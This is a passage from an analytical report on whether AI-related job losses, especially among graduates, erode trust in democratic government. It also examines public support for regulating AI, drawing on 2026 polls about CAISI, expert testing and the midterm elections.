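The University of Vienna acknowledges that the study didn't examine the psychological reasons for the effect. People might stop believing that hard work pays, which would be a loss of faith in meritocracy. But they might also expect politicians to side with technology companies or doubt that any government could cope, and neither of those reasons concerns meritocracy.

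Granulo suggests countering the loss of trust by telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's effect on work. This is reasonable, but the experiments tested a different message, about whether AI would create jobs. If governments reassured people about jobs and AI then replaced many workers, trust might fall further than if governments had said nothing.

#### Using AI and worrying about it

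Using AI seems to have a different effect from reading about job losses. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, some of whom used generative AI. Using it didn't make them feel that their jobs were at greater risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology. People might feel more threatened if their employer had introduced the tool shortly before layoffs.

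Expectations about AI's political effects also varied with people's reasons for working. In Jacobs's four-country survey, people who worked mainly for the money were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's political system, at 0.19 standard deviations above the average. Those who worked mainly for status were the least likely, at 0.16 below it. This doesn't fit the idea that ambitious people will be the first to turn against the system because of AI, but most of those who worked for status still had the jobs that gave it to them, and they might change their minds if they lost those jobs.

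### Did democracy depend on shared prosperity?

Acemoglu argues in his 2026 book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* that industrial growth gave workers a reason to support democratic institutions by raising most people's incomes (summarised in Dizikes, 2026, *Retooling to help democracy revive*). American middle-class incomes grew by 2.5% a year for about three decades after the Second World War, but by only about 0.5% a year in recent decades.

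Over 30 years, an income of $50,000 would grow to about $105,000 at 2.5% a year and $58,000 at 0.5%. Acemoglu argues that as computers took over well-paid jobs that hadn't required a degree, politics split along educational lines and workers without degrees became alienated from democratic institutions.

A study by Bienstman, Hense and Gangl (2024), as described by AlphaGalileo, supports part of this argument. It found that people in more unequal societies were more likely to feel that politicians don't listen to them, and trusted politics less as a result. The effect was stronger among people on the left. This suggests a simpler explanation for why inequality reduces trust than lost belief in merit, since people can feel ignored whether or not they think the rich deserve their money.

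But prosperity isn't enough to maintain trust. Americans' trust in government fell steeply between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, and much of the fall came while middle-class incomes were still growing quickly. Acemoglu himself says that higher wages alone won't win workers back, because they also want politicians who share their concerns and some of their values.

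On Acemoglu's account, a smaller pay gap between graduates and other workers could help restore support for democracy if it came from raises for people without degrees. Much of the recent narrowing came from such raises. If AI only lowered graduates' pay, democracy could lose support among graduates without regaining it among other workers.

### Would displaced graduates react in the same way?

Like the workers in these studies, graduates who lose out to AI would have prepared for jobs that no longer existed in the same numbers, and many would earn less than they expected. Some would probably blame the government or the parties that told them to go to college.

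Graduates would also usually have more to fall back on. A programmer who can't find work may become a project manager or move in with well-off parents, while a factory worker in a town with one large employer may have no similar option. Graduates are also more likely to vote and take part in politics in other ways. Disappointed graduates might campaign for new policies before they give up on the system, and if they did turn against it, they would probably oppose it more effectively than other people.

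The German results allow a rough estimate of how much disappointed graduates' votes would matter. Suppose AI pushed a tenth of all voters one standard deviation below the status they expected, and they reacted like the people in Kurer and van Staalduinen's study. Radical parties would gain 1 to 2 percentage points among those voters. Nationally, radical parties would gain 0.1 to 0.2 points and mainstream parties would lose about 0.3. Even if graduates reacted three times as strongly, mainstream parties would lose less than 1 point.

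The effect on trust in government would be larger if AI displaced many more people or if graduates' anger spread to their families and friends. But so far, the clear losses are mostly among young people in a few fields, who make up far less than a tenth of voters.

Anyone can fear AI, including people whose jobs are safe. A small loss of trust across the whole population could therefore matter more than a large loss among unemployed graduates, at least while there are few of them. The political danger would also depend less on the college wage premium, because people can worry about AI whether the premium is rising or falling.

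## Does lost trust weaken support for governing AI?

Distrust of government doesn't seem to stop people from wanting AI regulated. In 2026 about two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and about two-thirds doubted that it could regulate AI well. Distrust may weaken support for particular regulators more than support for regulation in general. Wanting rules doesn't reliably lead people to campaign for them.

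"Support for governing AI" can mean wanting rules, trusting the government to make them, accepting the judgement of expert bodies, or acting politically. A voter might want strict tests for new AI models but doubt that officials can run them, ignore the testers' verdict, and never contact a member of Congress about AI.

### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

In February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share at 68% in June and July, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Only 8% said the government had done too much.

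Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

Many people must both think the government has done too little about AI and lack confidence in it. If 65 out of 100 people hold the first view and 67 hold the second, at least 32 must hold both. Among Democrats, the early 2026 figures were 77% and 74%, so at least half held both views. In a single Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought the administration and Congress were taking AI's risks too lightly, and most wanted the government to write new rules.

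Pew asked whether the government could regulate AI effectively. People can doubt that and still accept the government's right to try, just as someone who thinks the police do a bad job usually wants better police rather than no police.

Confidence also depends on who is in power. Between Pew's two surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president.

| | Little or no confidence in government, 2024 | Little or no confidence, 2026 | Government has done too little, mid-2026 |
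|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | 80% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | 58% |

Democrats lost a lot of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, but they still support regulation the most. That is the opposite of what one would expect if distrust made people give up on rules. The table doesn't show that distrust increases demand for rules either, because Annenberg's question invites criticism of the current government. A Democrat who answers "too little" may partly mean that Trump is doing a bad job.

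The parties differ less when the question is more neutral. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October and 12% wanted less. Among Democrats, 74% wanted more, compared with 61% of Republicans, a gap of 13 points instead of 22.

People may turn to a government they distrust because they distrust technology companies more. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) describe an October survey of 2,980 people. In it, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies at all to develop data centres in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of the companies a key predictor of wanting regulation.

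Pew found the opposite order, with 67% lacking confidence in the government and 59% lacking confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. Pew asked about American companies in general, which could include a local bank with a chatbot, and this may explain some of the difference. Distrust of technology companies probably accounts for part of the demand for rules, but people who doubt companies and the government about equally seem to want rules too.

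### Do people with and without degrees want the same rules?

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems depended heavily on the alternative offered. When the only other option was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the other option was mandatory safety measures.

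The tables also compare people with and without a four-year degree. One question was about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models for security risks. It exists only by executive action, so a future president could abolish it unless Congress establishes it in law.

| Share who agree | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems need a guaranteed off switch | 87% | 85% |
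| Companies must show they can control AI smarter than humans before building it | 85% | 81% |
| Government review of advanced models should be required, not voluntary | 67% | 63% |
| Government experts should test models for safety | 65% | 56% |
| Congress should put CAISI into law | 73% | 58% |
| The US should develop shared safety standards with other countries | 64% | 49% |
| A temporary ban is better than mandatory safety measures | 13% | 25% |

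The survey included only 320 graduates, so gaps of less than about nine points could be due to chance. The two groups largely agree about what they want from AI companies, but they differ by 15 points on both CAISI and international cooperation.

Most of the gap in support for CAISI comes from opposition, with 21% of people without degrees opposed compared with 10% of graduates. People without degrees were also slightly more likely to be unsure. Party loyalty doesn't explain the gap, since Republicans and Democrats supported the proposal about equally. People without degrees might distrust an office staffed by graduates, or they might just dislike bureaucracy, which AIPI's question mentioned as an objection.

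None of this shows what would happen if AI lowered graduates' pay, because graduates wouldn't necessarily adopt the views of people without degrees. Even if a fifth of them did, support for CAISI among graduates would fall only from 73% to 70%.

Age made a much bigger difference than education. Only 41% of people aged 18 to 34 wanted CAISI put into law, compared with 78% of those over 65. This could matter because young workers have suffered the clearest job losses linked to AI. But Annenberg found that people under 30 were at least as likely as older people to say the government had done too little. Young people may want rules without wanting this office. AIPI's result may also be unreliable, since it comes from 215 young people on web panels, where young respondents often answer carelessly.

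### Would people accept the experts' judgement?

AI governance relies heavily on specialists. Most voters can't check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who tested it. Degrees are one reason to believe those testers are competent. If the public stopped respecting degrees, the testers could lose some of their authority.

Independent experts are still the most popular choice to regulate AI. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would trust most:

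- Independent experts outside government and the AI industry: 48%
- A new federal agency for AI: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- An international organisation: 21%
- None of those listed: 17%

This is modest support, since about half of the respondents didn't pick independent experts even though they could make three choices. Some who did may have cared more about independence than expertise. CAISI is part of the government, so it can't count on the same goodwill.

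People can want an official regulator without ranking it among the bodies they trust most. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, more than twice the share who picked a new federal agency in Navigator's survey. The word "bipartisan" probably raised support. Many people also haven't decided who should be in charge, and a third weren't sure when Annenberg asked whether federal or state governments should take the lead.

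These polls can't show whether respect for degrees affects trust in AI evaluators. That would require asking the same people how much they respect degrees and whether they would accept an evaluator's verdict. There is some indirect evidence against a strong link. The share of Americans who call a college education very important halved between 2013 and 2025, yet independent experts still came first in Navigator's poll a year later. But trust in experts might have been higher before.

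The link between lost trust and support for governing AI may also be weak. Lower pay for biologists wouldn't make their safety tests less reliable. Even if people suspected that evaluators had used AI to get their degrees, the evaluators could prove their ability in other ways. If they report that a model can break into a computer network, another team can repeat the attack. Tests involving dangerous biology are harder to check because publishing the details could help an attacker. For those tests, the public has to rely more on the testers' reputation.

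If the law lets a regulator block an unsafe model, the company has to comply whether or not the public respects its officials. Public respect matters more when Congress decides whether to create or fund the regulator, or when officials block something popular. CAISI is vulnerable to losing that respect because it depends on agreements with companies and has no law to protect it.

People who distrust experts might also prefer stricter rules. In AIPI's survey, people without degrees were about twice as likely as graduates to prefer a ban to safety measures. A ban might appeal to someone who doesn't trust officials to decide which models are safe. But AIPI didn't ask for reasons, and its version of the ban would still require someone to judge when research had shown that more powerful systems were safe.

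Distrust of a particular president may matter more than distrust of credentials. In the same survey, 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported testing by government experts, although more Democrats than Republicans wanted review to be compulsory. Democrats may have been thinking of the Trump administration's experts. When AIPI asked about making CAISI stable across administrations, 67% of Democrats supported it. The gap on expert testing could be due to chance, but people could reasonably want strong regulation and still worry about who runs it.

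### From opinion to action

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether political messages about AI make people want new policies and campaign for them. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation. The optimistic version promised new jobs and support for the technology, while the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Participants could then sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

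Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (could be zero) |

The balanced statement increased people's support for government intervention but made them less willing to sign a petition for it. Most of this drop came from people without clear views about AI and jobs. After reading that AI might create or destroy jobs, someone could reasonably want the government to prepare but not know which petition to sign.

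In Battiston and colleagues' study, the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, but the pessimistic one had no clear effect. Their conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation therefore applies only to the first two. A campaign against white-collar job losses would probably sound most like the pessimistic statement. On this evidence, it would persuade more people that the government should act, but wouldn't make them more or less likely to act themselves.

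Almost 43% of all participants said in the survey that they would sign the petition, but only about 3% signed it on the website. The researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the statements' effect on actual signing is unknown.

When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the policies they wanted no longer differed by which statement they had read. But one statement from an invented politician is much weaker than a long campaign, and Americans have since become more interested in AI. In Navigator's polls, the share who put it among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

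#### When the threat is personal

People may react differently when they see AI do their own work. In an unpublished study by Anelli and co-authors (2025), which Battiston and colleagues summarise, workers watched videos of a language model performing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos made them favour policies that restrict the technology, such as automation taxes and AI regulation, but didn't change their views on ordinary redistribution.

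So an accountant who watches AI prepare accounts might want to tax or restrict the software without changing their view of unemployment benefits. That would be a problem for governments that plan to let AI spread freely and compensate the people who lose out.

Restricting AI to protect jobs is also different from making it safe. A law requiring a human accountant to sign every set of accounts would protect accountants' jobs, but it wouldn't require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities. Someone who wants that law might have no opinion about CAISI. Concern about job losses is also only one source of support for regulation. When Navigator Research asked people for their two biggest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, while 35% chose economic harm, including job losses.

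### Could threatened graduates strengthen the demand for rules?

Graduates are more likely than other people to vote and take part in politics, so their job losses might strengthen support for governing AI. Jacobin's *The Democratic Coalition Still Has a Class Problem* (2026) reports that, according to early survey data, the electorate in the November midterm elections tilted towards graduates.

Graduates' votes alone would make little difference. Suppose graduates are 40% of adults but 50% of voters. Based on AIPI's figures, support for putting CAISI into law would be 64% among all adults and 65.5% among voters. Graduates could have much more influence by organising. Unemployed lawyers and programmers know how to draft a bill, explain a technical problem to a senator or run a campaign, and they would have time to do it. Turchin fears that people like them will turn against the political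 system, but they could use the same skills to get laws passed.

Many people are worried enough about AI that they might support governing it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 41% of employed people feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Navigator Research found that 51% of women with college degrees were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 40% of all adults.

But there is no good evidence yet that fear for one's job makes people more active. The pessimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment didn't raise willingness to sign, and in the British and American experiments described earlier, a similar message made people less willing to engage politically with AI. Graduates who have lost work might behave differently, but none of these experiments focused on them.

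People with little to lose at work may be easier to mobilise. In Battiston and colleagues' study, the pessimistic statement made people over 65 about 7 points more likely to say they would sign a petition, although most people of that age have retired. The researchers checked many groups, so this result could be due to chance, but it fits their broader conclusion that people worry about job losses across society rather than about losing their own jobs.

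Graduates who do organise may also ask for rules that mainly help themselves. Lawyers, for example, could campaign to stop AI from drafting contracts. Such a ban would regulate AI, but it could keep legal advice expensive for everyone else and do nothing about the risks that CAISI tests for.

### AI and jobs in the 2026 midterms

About four in ten voters in November named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The poll can't show how much AI mattered, because a voter afraid of losing an office job to AI would probably have chosen the economy, as would one worried about grocery prices.

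Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, were a more visible issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their community. Annenberg found that opposition grew from 49% to 61% in about four months, even though expectations of AI's overall effect on the country barely changed.

A data centre is easier to campaign against than white-collar job loss, because it is in a known place and local people can try to block its planning approval. AI has so far affected office work largely by leading employers to hire fewer young people, and someone who never got an interview may not know whether AI was the reason. People who missed out on the same job are also unlikely to know each other.

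People may oppose a data centre because they worry about electricity bills or the environment rather than AI. But rules for AI seem to make some people more willing to accept one. In AIPI's survey, 57% would rather keep new data centres out of their community than allow them without any rules for AI. Only 38% would rather keep them out than allow them with safety requirements and help for displaced workers, such as retraining.

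#### Which party speaks for threatened workers?

Voters in both parties want the government to protect workers from AI, but neither party has won much trust on the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, thought protecting American workers should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

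Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, also from September 2026, reports a significant advantage for the Democrats instead. Rasmussen's result covers voters, while Labow's covers all adults, many of whom don't vote. The option to choose neither party may also matter, because people who lean slightly towards the Democrats on AI might name them in one poll and say "neither" in another. In that case, the advantage is real but weak.

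The parties show some sign of competing over AI and jobs. *最先拥抱AI的民主党，为何被AI反噬* (2026), an academic article reposted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 before the midterms, argues that Republicans were trying a more active jobs policy to build a cross-class coalition, while Democrats had no coherent response. Democrats then did well in the midterms, but Jacobin attributes this to a backlash against Trump and the large share of graduates among voters, so the result is poor evidence of which party voters prefer on AI.

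Democrats rely heavily on graduates, so they have an obvious reason to take up white-collar job loss. But Jacobin argues that they will need more working-class voters to win in 2028, and a campaign about laid-off programmers might not attract them. A promise to protect all workers from AI would have wider appeal, but may still win fewer votes than politicians hope. Borwein and co-authors (2024), cited by Battiston and colleagues, found that candidates gain less from promising to protect workers against automation than from promising to protect them against offshoring.

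Battiston and colleagues also suggest that parties have avoided the subject because they can't tell who will gain or lose from AI. This reason for caution weakens as the losses become easier to identify, as they already have for young programmers.
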